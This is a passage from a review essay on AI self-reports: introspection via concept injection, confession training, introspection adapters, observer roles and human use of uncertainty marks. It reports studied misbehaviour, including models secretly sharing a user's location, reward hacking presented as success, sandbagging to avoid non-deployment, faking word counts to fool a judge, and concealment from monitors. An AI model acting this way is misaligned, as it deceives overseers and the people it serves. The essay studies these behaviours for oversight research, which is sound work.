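|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Some of the larger models did better, with one above 0.9 on AIME. When the training and test problems come from the same dataset, the paper's tables include the AUROC of 0.67 above and calibration errors of up to 0.14, although the text reports that every AUROC is above 0.7 and every calibration error is below 0.1.

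Probes trained on one maths test mostly worked on the others, but a probe trained on GSM8K was barely better than chance on logic. Even within maths, probes trained on the easier tests were less well calibrated on AIME, with calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.28. A token that depended on the same information might therefore need different thresholds for different kinds of problem.

The probe also worked before the model had written its answer. Its accuracy on MATH was 79% at best, and only 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through the passage leading to the answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model anticipates whether its answer will be right. As with ReVISE's tokens, problem difficulty could explain some of this accuracy, since a probe that only detected hard problems would also work early.

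Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. The models had information about correctness that they weren't using to decide when to stop. This fits the results for Settle, where the end-of-thinking token became informative only after training. A good probe shows that a token could depend on the relevant internal state, but not that any existing token does.

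### Planting a state

The most direct test of dependence is to change a model's activations while leaving the text alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published October 2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it noticed anything.

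Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the public models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. A detection counted only if the model claimed it before the concept appeared in its response, because otherwise the model might have worked out the concept from its own words.

When Lindsey injected the vectors while the model answered unrelated questions whose answer was no, it didn't say yes more often. This suggests that the vectors don't simply make the model say yes. Another version of the prompt tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about bread. In that version, it could talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing, and its detection rate was still 18%.

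In a further experiment, similar to forcing a control token, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the word's vector into the activations from before the response, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes gave a made-up reason for it. A model's statement that it meant to emit "stop" could therefore depend on its earlier activations, but editing those activations can also change the statement.

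Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and notes that normal use doesn't involve injected vectors. He could verify only whether a model detected an injected concept and named it correctly. A model's added remark that a thought felt "overly intense" may be made up.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and counted only coherent responses. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections and Llama 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Qwen often detected an injection without identifying the concept, and 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

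Lederman and Mahowald's controls show that an injection can easily produce false reports. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent responses at the highest injection strength. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real, because Qwen made such claims less often than it reported injected thoughts.

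Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled these trials as injections too. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated internal state and neither, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Their reports may therefore mean only that something is odd, whether in the prompt or in their internal state.

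Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector might not be introspecting. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network got too large. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the right state, but the program wouldn't need to represent itself as having states. This matters more for claims about self-awareness than for oversight, where such a program would be very useful, provided that it didn't also react to odd prompts.

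*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some internal features promote the answer "no" by default, and an injection activates other features that suppress them. Training to refuse requests seems to strengthen the default. Removing the activation direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. So a model can answer "no" even when its internal features have responded to an injection.

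The kind of training also mattered. OLMo-3.1-32B's detection rate was 14.4 points above its false-alarm rate after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but 13.5 points below it after training only to imitate the preferred responses. Models learn many control tokens purely by imitation, which may be a poor way to connect a report to an internal state. But these models weren't learning a token for injected thoughts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

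### The case against reading tokens as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it is a mistake to read any text a model writes before its answer as if a person had written it, as readers tend to do. They argue that when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the next step differs from the last only in having one more token in the context, whereas a person says "aha" when something has changed in their mind.

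Their main evidence comes from small transformers trained to solve mazes. Each training example included a trace from A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether the traces that the models wrote were valid. Trace validity was only loosely correlated with solution correctness. The researchers then changed the training data by pairing each maze with a trace from a different maze. Models trained entirely on these swapped traces solved about as many mazes as models trained on correct traces, or more, while models trained on a mixture of the two did worse. A consistent pattern in the traces seems to have mattered more than their meaning.

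Trace length was misleading too. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for open spaces with no walls, where there was almost nothing to work out. In one study, showing people a model's reasoning or a summary of it made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

These results are a reason to doubt that a token reports what happens inside the model when the only evidence is the token's name. They don't refute the evidence from the tests above. The maze experiments show that a model can get right answers without meaningful traces, but not that a token stays meaningless when its training labels are facts about the model, such as which answers the model got wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for tool calls, because these must have a meaning outside the model.

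The argument about "aha" is also too hasty. The model computes its activations from the text alone, but they can still contain information that isn't obvious from the text. Zhang and colleagues' probes find some information in them about whether the current answer is right. "Aha" could report that information, but whether it does is an empirical question, and the word itself is no evidence either way.

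Two other replies to Kambhampati and colleagues are weaker. A forced "stop" reliably ended the reasoning in experiments by Cui and colleagues, but a token can control a model without reporting anything about it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has a favourable result, but it concerns explanations written after the fact, which Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly exclude from their criticism.

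### When the right word is missing

A model can also be in a state for which it has no token. If it is still undecided but can emit only "done" or "impossible", either token will be false, even if the model would have emitted an "undecided" token had one been available.

Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, published in July, shows how much this can matter. GLM-5.2, a model from the company Z.ai, played a text adventure on a limited budget of moves. To stop early, it had to declare its quest "complete" or "unreachable". If it really completed the quest, the game ended automatically, so every declaration of "complete" was false. Bronder later added the verdict "incomplete" and repeated the same four games, ten times each:

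| How the game ended | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete" | 22 | 7 |
| "Unreachable" | 16 | 0 |
| "Incomplete" | Not available | 28 |
| Budget ran out | 2 | 5 |

With two verdicts, the model looks like one that habitually makes false claims. With three, it looks much more cautious.

However, the new word may not explain all of the change, because some of it could come from the model that interpreted the player's output. The player wrote ordinary sentences, and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, translated them into verdicts. In the first series, this interpreter was instructed to record "unreachable" if "complete" didn't fit. In the second, it was instructed to choose the weaker claim in doubtful cases. In a later series, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the interpreter recorded a halt with the verdict "complete" and a confidence of 0.75. Such errors were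 uncommon, and 245 of the 256 halts in that series matched what the player had said. But because they do occur, a log should keep the model's own words next to the verdict.

A model also needs a clear definition of the verdict. After Bronder added one sentence explaining what counted as completing the quest, false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. Most players in those games never declared a verdict, because they kept trying to finish the quest. Some of the earlier false verdicts may therefore have come from misunderstanding the word "complete".

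Adding words doesn't always help. Singh and colleagues gave their models a separate option for manipulated prompts, and the models still couldn't choose correctly. In Bronder's game, nothing can prove the answer "incomplete" wrong, so a model that always chose it would never make a false claim, but it would also never report anything useful. Bronder says the results show verdicts moving from one category to another, not that the model used the new category accurately.

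The required answer format can also suppress a model's report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that making Gemma 3 27B answer in a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" format reduced its detection of injected concepts, but this did not happen with the larger Qwen3-235B.

Bronder's study is a single demonstration with one player model in one invented world. The main comparison uses only four games, and the two series ran at different times, so the company hosting the model could have changed it in between. The outcomes were also inconsistent. With two verdicts, only one of the four games ended the same way in at least eight of its ten runs. Bronder doesn't claim that effects of this size would appear elsewhere.

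## Longer self-reports: confessions, reporting adapters and a separate observer role

In a longer self-report, the model can describe a situation that no fixed token covers. Suppose a company asks an assistant for a press release of under 200 words that quotes two customers. The assistant finds one quote and invents the other. A verification token could mark the release as "unverified", while a report could state that the release has 187 words, that the second quote is invented, and that the instructions don't make clear whether the customers may be named.

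The company then has more to check. It can count the words and call the second customer, but if the report leaves something out, such as a wrong sales figure, the company will find that only by going through the release itself. Researchers have similar trouble scoring such reports. A program can compute an AUROC for a token from an answer key, but researchers usually need another model to judge whether a page of text discloses the right thing, and that model makes mistakes too.

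A fixed structure helps when a model mentions the relevant fact but draws the wrong conclusion from it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks to measure reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. In 404 of 681 reward-hacking runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method in its own text, but in 291 of those it presented the shortcut as a success. A form that lists every instruction and requires a verdict on each makes the model state whether the shortcut broke one.

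### Admitting small mistakes, then a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model that learns to admit trivial mistakes will also reveal a hidden objective. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two conversations from each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant truthfully says yes or no. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers, so the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

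None of these conversations involved tools or objectives. In the tests, the model worked through tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions that gave it a second objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it booked flights for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, whatever the price. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked it whether it had a hidden objective.

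The original model always denied having a hidden objective, which gave an F1 score of 0. The retrained model scored 0.98 and claimed one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. On three of the four tasks, giving the model a harmless cover story to tell did not reduce this.

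Interrogation worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice question with more open ones, the model denied more. So a short answer from a fixed set can make the longer report that follows more honest.

The model needed little self-knowledge for this, because the objective was written in its instructions. When Li and colleagues had the retrained model answer questions about runs by the original GPT-4.1, it detected hidden objectives only slightly less well than in its own runs, though it recovered fewer details. An objective learned in training would not appear in the text, and the researchers caution that their results might not extend to that case.

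Training made the model worse at following system instructions, which may explain some of its honesty, because it had to break one of those instructions to reveal its objective. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the original model followed the system instruction 72% of the time and the retrained model 61%. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. Training had no significant effect on how often the model completed its hidden objectives or evaded a monitor.

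In a further experiment, the researchers used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. When the training labels followed the answer key, the model's honesty about hidden objectives mostly disappeared. When the labels followed the model's beliefs, so that it "admitted" that correct answers were false, much of the honesty came back. The training seems to get a model to state what it believes, so it can't correct a report in which the model is sincerely mistaken.

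In the other experiment, they trained only on the admissions and left the false answers as context. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and interrogation recovered no details on any task. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to admit mistakes it would make itself. Chaurasia, Tan and Li later pointed out that a model trained this way makes more factual mistakes on similar questions. According to the title of their follow-up, off-policy honesty training, which uses examples the model wouldn't produce by itself, generalizes better. Whether a model has to learn from its own mistakes is therefore still in dispute.

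Agents can also learn through training to report misbehavior during a task. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved, which cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%.

### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

In OpenAI's confession method, described in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model first answers normally and then writes a report in a fixed format. The report lists the objectives a good answer should have met, analyses whether the answer met each one, and ends with any uncertainties, conflicts or judgement calls. A second model judges the report, which is rewarded only for honesty. This reward is separate from the one for the answer, so a model that cheats can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for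 admitting it. The method doesn't require the model to learn to give false answers.

A model can fool the judge of its confessions just as it can fool the judge of its answers. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will still be the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Reinforcement learning then favours the trick. For the confession, let h be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more on average whenever

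h > d

The difficulty of the programming task no longer affects the comparison between confessing and falsely denying. Even if the judge accepts half of all false denials, a model that can point to the line of code where it cheated should be able to convince the judge more than half the time. Confirming one admitted fault is also easier for the judge than searching a whole answer for faults.

This argument is convincing for cheating that leaves evidence in the text, but weaker for the invented customer quote. A judge that can't check with the customer might accept a denial as readily as an admission. If so, h equals d and training favors neither answer. Barak and colleagues also found that models fail to confess more often when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they broke it on purpose.

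A developer could measure h and d before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that, in a logic task without confessions, a similar calculation can predict when reinforcement learning will teach a model to bluff. Models mostly stayed honest if the reward for a real success was more than about 1/p times the reward for a bluff, where p is the model's success rate before this training. For a model with p = 0.66, 1/p is about 1.5.

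OpenAI tested its argument with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence. In one of them, a letter from a chef trying tennis, the sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same weak model also judged the confessions, yet their accuracy on such answers rose to nearly 100%. In its confession about the letter, the model wrote that it had tried to alternate the counts and had annotated them, but had failed.

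This shows that a model can learn to cheat a judge and confess honestly to the same judge. However, OpenAI did not run the same training without rewarding confessions, so it is unclear how honest the confessions would have been anyway. Word counts are also close to the ideal case for the argument, because anyone can check an admission by counting the words in one sentence.

In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues used several new tests to compare a model's confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. After misbehaving, the trained model more often wrote that this had made it fail an objective, and less often wrote that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred.

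In one test, however, the model gave a full confession less often after training. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they are serious for an auditor because a wrong answer without a stated motive looks like an ordinary mistake.

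### Confessions against reasoning traces

If a model has written out its reasoning, a monitor could read that instead of a confession. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession, the reasoning trace or both, using OpenAI's existing tests of how well monitors detect properties of a model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the trace, but in some cases the confession improved its score.

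The tests partly explain this. Many of them measure whether a hint or a bias influenced an answer, while a confession covers failures to meet objectives. A model could be swayed by a hint, meet every objective and have nothing to confess, though an overseer might well want to know about the hint. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what the form covers and never mention a problem that the form's designers did not foresee. Such a problem can appear by accident in a reasoning trace, which isn't limited to what a form covers.

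Reasoning traces can also omit or misrepresent what a model did. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes coding models that submitted reward hacks while their reasoning left the hacks out or presented them as legitimate. The models could recognize these tricks as reward hacks, but they rationalized them when evaluating their own actions. This is a problem for confessions too, because they are also self-evaluations.

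Confessions do have the advantage of not depending on readable reasoning, and OpenAI found that they worked even when the model wrote no reasoning. The judge also works without an answer key, so a developer can add confessions to all of its ordinary reinforcement learning. So far, the results support using a confession alongside the trace but not in place of it.

### Adapters that make a model describe its training

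Confessions cover one answer at a time. An auditor may instead want to know what a model has learned to do in general, for example whether someone trained it to promote one country's interests. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed this by training an adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights added to a model.

The researchers began with Llama 3.3 70B and made hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour. One copy introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, another played down fire risks, and another always chose the cheapest home. They then attached the same adapter to each copy and asked whether the model had any unusual characteristics. They trained the adapter to produce the correct description while keeping the copy's own weights fixed. Since all the copies get the same questions, the adapter can give the right description only if it uses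 differences in their weights. A second stage, using direct preference optimization, trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over plausible wrong ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This is a real lead, but someone using the adapter gets one report at a time rather than ten guesses.

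In other tests, the adapter often found symptoms without the cause:

| Model under test | What the adapter revealed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models that comply with harmful requests in code | A summary of its reports named the missing refusals in 57.8% of runs | The code itself |
| A model trained to exploit the biases of a scoring model | 16 of 52 learned behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter | The goal of getting a high score |
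| Two models that sandbag | Some form of sandbagging, in 33.0% of responses | When the models sandbag |

The adapter claimed sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from models that sandbag, but also in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. A single claim therefore multiplies the odds that a model sandbags by about 2.1 (33.0/15.8). If one model in ten sandbags, a claim raises the probability from 10% to about 19%. This is still better than the ten methods in the original study of these models, none of which reliably identified the sandbaggers.

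The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the behaviours it had learned to describe, it often reported those behaviours anyway. Including models with harmless behaviours in the training data cut correct descriptions of harmful ones on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. Its reports therefore depend on its training examples as well as on the model it describes.

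The adapter seems to bring out information that the model already has. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, a very small adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector to the activations more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense of privileged access.

### An observer in the same model

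An adapter can describe a model's habits, but a supervisor often wants to ask about a particular conversation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that also plays the assistant. A supervisor can pause a conversation at any point and ask the observer what the assistant did or would do next. Both roles use the same weights, so the observer can draw on the computation behind the assistant's words. The assistant never sees the questions or the replies.

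The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the observer on about 25,000 examples each of questions about the future and questions about the past. For questions about the future, they sampled five responses from the assistant and had another model write questions whose answers held for at least four of them. For questions about the past, they gave the assistant a secret trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. They then hid that instruction and trained the observer to answer questions about the response.

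The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the observer to reason before answering. In one task, the observer predicted how often the assistant would show some behaviour if the user's message were different. Its reward was a reversed Brier score, like the one in Self-Verifying Refinement, but with the measured rate in place of a 1 or 0. For most of the training, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep its outputs close to the original model's, to keep its behaviour from changing.

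The tests asked whether the assistant had given in to a user's opinion, lied under pressure, cheated on a coding task, made a false claim or let irrelevant values sway an estimate. One false claim was that it had run code when it had not, like the claimed checks in earlier sections. These are the average results on the original assistant's conversations:

| Who answers the question | Mean AUROC |
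|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant, after similar training in its own role | 0.877 |
| Assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a model that reads the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Original assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

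The paper attributes part of the observer's success to privileged access, because two larger models did much worse after training on the same data. The individual tests make this less convincing:

| Test | Cases | Observer | Honesty training with an extra prompt | Nemotron, observer's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.607 |
| Lying under pressure | 146 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.647 |
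| Cheating on code | 40 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.775 |
| False claims | 400 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.562 |
| Values swaying estimates | 262 | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on false claims by reading the conversation, without special training, so that test doesn't require access to the assistant's internals. Yet Nemotron was close to chance on it. Something else must have caused Nemotron's low score, such as a poor fit between the training and the model. Inkling-Small had the same problem, scoring at most 0.627. A fairer test of privileged access would train a strong monitor like GLM-5.3 on the observer's data.

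The test on cheating used only 20 cases of cheating and 20 without, so its AUROC compares 400 pairs, and the gap between 0.985 and 0.965 is eight pairs. The test on lying used equal numbers of lies and honest answers, although the researchers had found only 73 usable lies and 3,983 honest answers. If a monitor caught two thirds of the lies and wrongly flagged a fifth of the honest answers, only about one in 17 of its flags would be right when lies are as rare as the researchers found them.

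The figure of 0.907 also doesn't come from a long report. The researchers started the observer's reply with an answer tag and read off the probabilities of the possible answers, which is how software uses a control token. When the observer reasoned first and then stated a percentage, it scored 0.823, close to GLM-5.3's 0.822. The researchers suspect the score fell because stated percentages are too coarse. That may not be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.3 scored about the same in both formats, unless reasoning made up for what it lost to the coarser scale. They did not measure the accuracy of the observer's free-form answers.

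An activation oracle predicted features of a response before the assistant wrote it with 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for the observer. The comparison leaves out monitors that read reasoning traces, because the researchers turned off the assistant's reasoning to make monitoring harder. None of the models had a hidden objective from further training, whereas AuditBench tests models that do.

Training the observer also changed the assistant, despite the effort to keep it unchanged. When the researchers resampled some of the training prompts, only 70% of the labels about future behaviour and 34% of those about hidden traits still fitted the new responses. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that this mismatch could be a problem. In its experiments on a smaller model, trained self-explanations followed the model's current behaviour only if at least about 70% of the labels agreed with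 that behaviour. At 60% or less, the explanations fitted neither the current model nor the original. The observer did better than these results would suggest and scored 0.899 on the changed assistant's conversations.

### More honest, or only more thorough?

In December 2025, before the observer, the adapters and OpenAI's analysis appeared, Sam Marks of Anthropic raised several reservations about training models to report on themselves. He had worked on a rival form of honesty training, so he was not neutral, and he later helped develop introspection adapters.

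Marks accepted that such training can correct dishonesty. In his group's experiments, it raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% in five unfamiliar settings, three of them with models trained to lie. But he argued that it works only if the training includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. A model that already says elephants are larger than mice won't become more honest by practising that answer. This fits the experiments by Li and colleagues, in which training on admissions alone had little effect.

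Marks applied the same reasoning to confessions. OpenAI's tests gave models a reason to misbehave in the answer but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards, and the untrained model already confessed fairly well. OpenAI found no deliberate omissions in the confessions it examined, either before or after training. Marks therefore guessed that training had made confessions more thorough but not more honest. The later analysis by Barak and colleagues fits his guess, because the main change was from "unsure" to a definite admission. Definite admissions are still useful to an overseer, but these results don't show what would happen if a model had learned to conceal something.

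The experiment with the weak judge comes closer to an answer because the model had learned to deceive the judge. But it had no comparison run without confession training, so Marks's reservation still applies. He expected confessions in such a run to stay as accurate, or even improve as the model learned how the trick worked. AuditBench does test self-reports against trained concealment, as Marks demanded, and the adapters did well on it. However, they are a different method from confessions, and they produced many false reports.

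Marks was optimistic that a separate channel for honest statements could work, but wrote that attempts to create one hadn't clearly succeeded. The hope is that text in a special format will contain everything the assistant knows without inheriting its tendency to lie. His group had tried several ways to train such a channel, but none did better than training the assistant to be honest in general and adding the special format only when questioning it.

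The observer is the best evidence so far that a separate channel can help. It scored 0.907, compared with 0.877 when the assistant had similar training in its own role, although the second run used fewer tasks and somewhat different settings. The observer has a smaller and less consistent lead over honesty training with a special prompt, the approach that Marks's group favoured. That approach averaged 0.884 and matched or beat the observer on three of the five tests. The observer's higher average comes entirely from the test on estimates, where the question is how the assistant would respond to a different message, a task close to what the observer practised. However, the researchers chose the best of nine honesty-trained versions by their test scores, which favours honesty training.

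Observer training also made the assistant more candid when asked directly. On the trained assistant's conversations, a plain follow-up question scored 0.892, up from 0.776 with the original assistant, while the observer scored 0.899. After this training, the separate observer role adds very little to asking the assistant directly.

The two roles share weights, so dishonesty could spread from the assistant to the observer as easily as honesty spread the other way. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two more strictly by keeping the honest persona in an adapter that is off while the assistant works, so training the persona can't change the assistant. But the adapter runs on top of the assistant's weights, so the persona may not be free of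 whatever the assistant has learned to hide.

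## What people gain from marks and reports

The scores for confessions, adapters and observers measure how accurate a report is, not whether it helps anyone. If an assistant's report identifies a customer quote in a press release as invented, it provides transparency, because the company can see the model's account of its own work. The report improves oversight only if someone then removes a quote they would otherwise have published.

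To measure oversight, researchers have to give people a task with known answers, show marks to only some of them, and count the mistakes each group misses. Participants in the experiments below saw hedges, labels, highlights, banners or the verdicts of a separate checker rather than control tokens that a model had learned to emit, so the evidence about control tokens is indirect. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model to put an "uncertain" marker in its reasoning and compares where the marker appears with whether the answer is right, but this comparison measures the marker's accuracy, not its effect on readers.

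### Recognising a doubtful answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. With ordinary explanations, 122 participants separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about correctness that the explanations didn't convey.

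Another 179 participants read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and they were more confident when the model expressed more certainty. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. But this result was simulated, because no participant saw only matched explanations.

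Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. On multiple-choice questions they also had to choose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers they rejected. These were hard exam questions, and most participants didn't know enough to answer them alone. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, ask an expert or decline to act.

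In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But*, participants could look things up. The researchers gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For two of these groups, half of the engine's answers began with a hedge:

| What participants saw | Agreed with the engine | Answered correctly |
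|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedges raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points. The four-point gain from the impersonal ones could be due to chance. Neither group that saw hedges did better than people without the engine, which isn't surprising because the engine was wrong half the time. On the questions it got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without the engine.

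Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges couldn't have helped by identifying the wrong answers. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on questions with a hedge and 73.6% on questions without one. The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful in general. An accurate mark might help more, but if people oversee a model better with a mark, that isn't evidence that the mark is accurate.

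### Showing a verdict or the evidence for it

The experiments most like a test of verification tokens come from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a separate model to check sentences written by Gemini. The checker searches the web, selects quotes, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups of about 70 people saw different forms of its output, and a tenth worked unaided. These are some of the results for the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident:

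| What participants saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct, no significant change |
| Verdict alone | Better than unaided | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than unaided | Worse than unaided |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Worse than unaided |

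The fullest reports helped most when the checker was right, but they also misled people when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Only the search results with quotes clearly improved it, from 69.3% to 73.3%. A verdict alone, which most resembles a verification token, did not. But the checker was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, and a more accurate one would mislead people less often.

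Practice also changed the results. In a later round with people from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotes no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that tests a display only on new reviewers could choose one that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

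The checker's confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences people should read. Software accepted the checker's verdict on 1,638 sentences and sent the other 280 to people, who saw the search results and quotes. When the readers' majority vote decided those 280, the combined system was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. By these figures, about 125 of the roughly 168 remaining errors were in sentences that nobody read.

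### Trusting a mark too much

People can mistake a statement of confidence for a claim that something was checked. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one participant described how she would interpret a very confident chatbot: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

The same researchers showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plants, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most screenshots had a confidence mark, a source mark or both. Among people who saw a confidence mark, the average accuracy rating out of 5 was 3.77 when the mark showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. The confidence level therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, though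 both effects were small. The experiment measured opinions, and participants didn't have to catch errors.

Marks can also replace the checking they are meant to encourage. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks at several levels of detail. Marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marks on the relations stated in an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less.

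Even a plain warning may not change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. The study had 2,610 participants, enough to detect fairly small effects. The banners changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, so they added transparency without improving oversight.

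Over-reliance on marks can also distort measurements of their accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models then looked much more accurate when the researchers scored them against those labels. A company could make the same mistake by showing reviewers a "verified" token and then asking whether it is right. Reviewers should judge a sample of outputs before seeing the marks.

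Longer reports may make this worse. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. A confession that explains at length how the model met every instruction could reassure a reviewer in the same way, even if one of its explanations is false.

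### Ignoring marks that are often wrong

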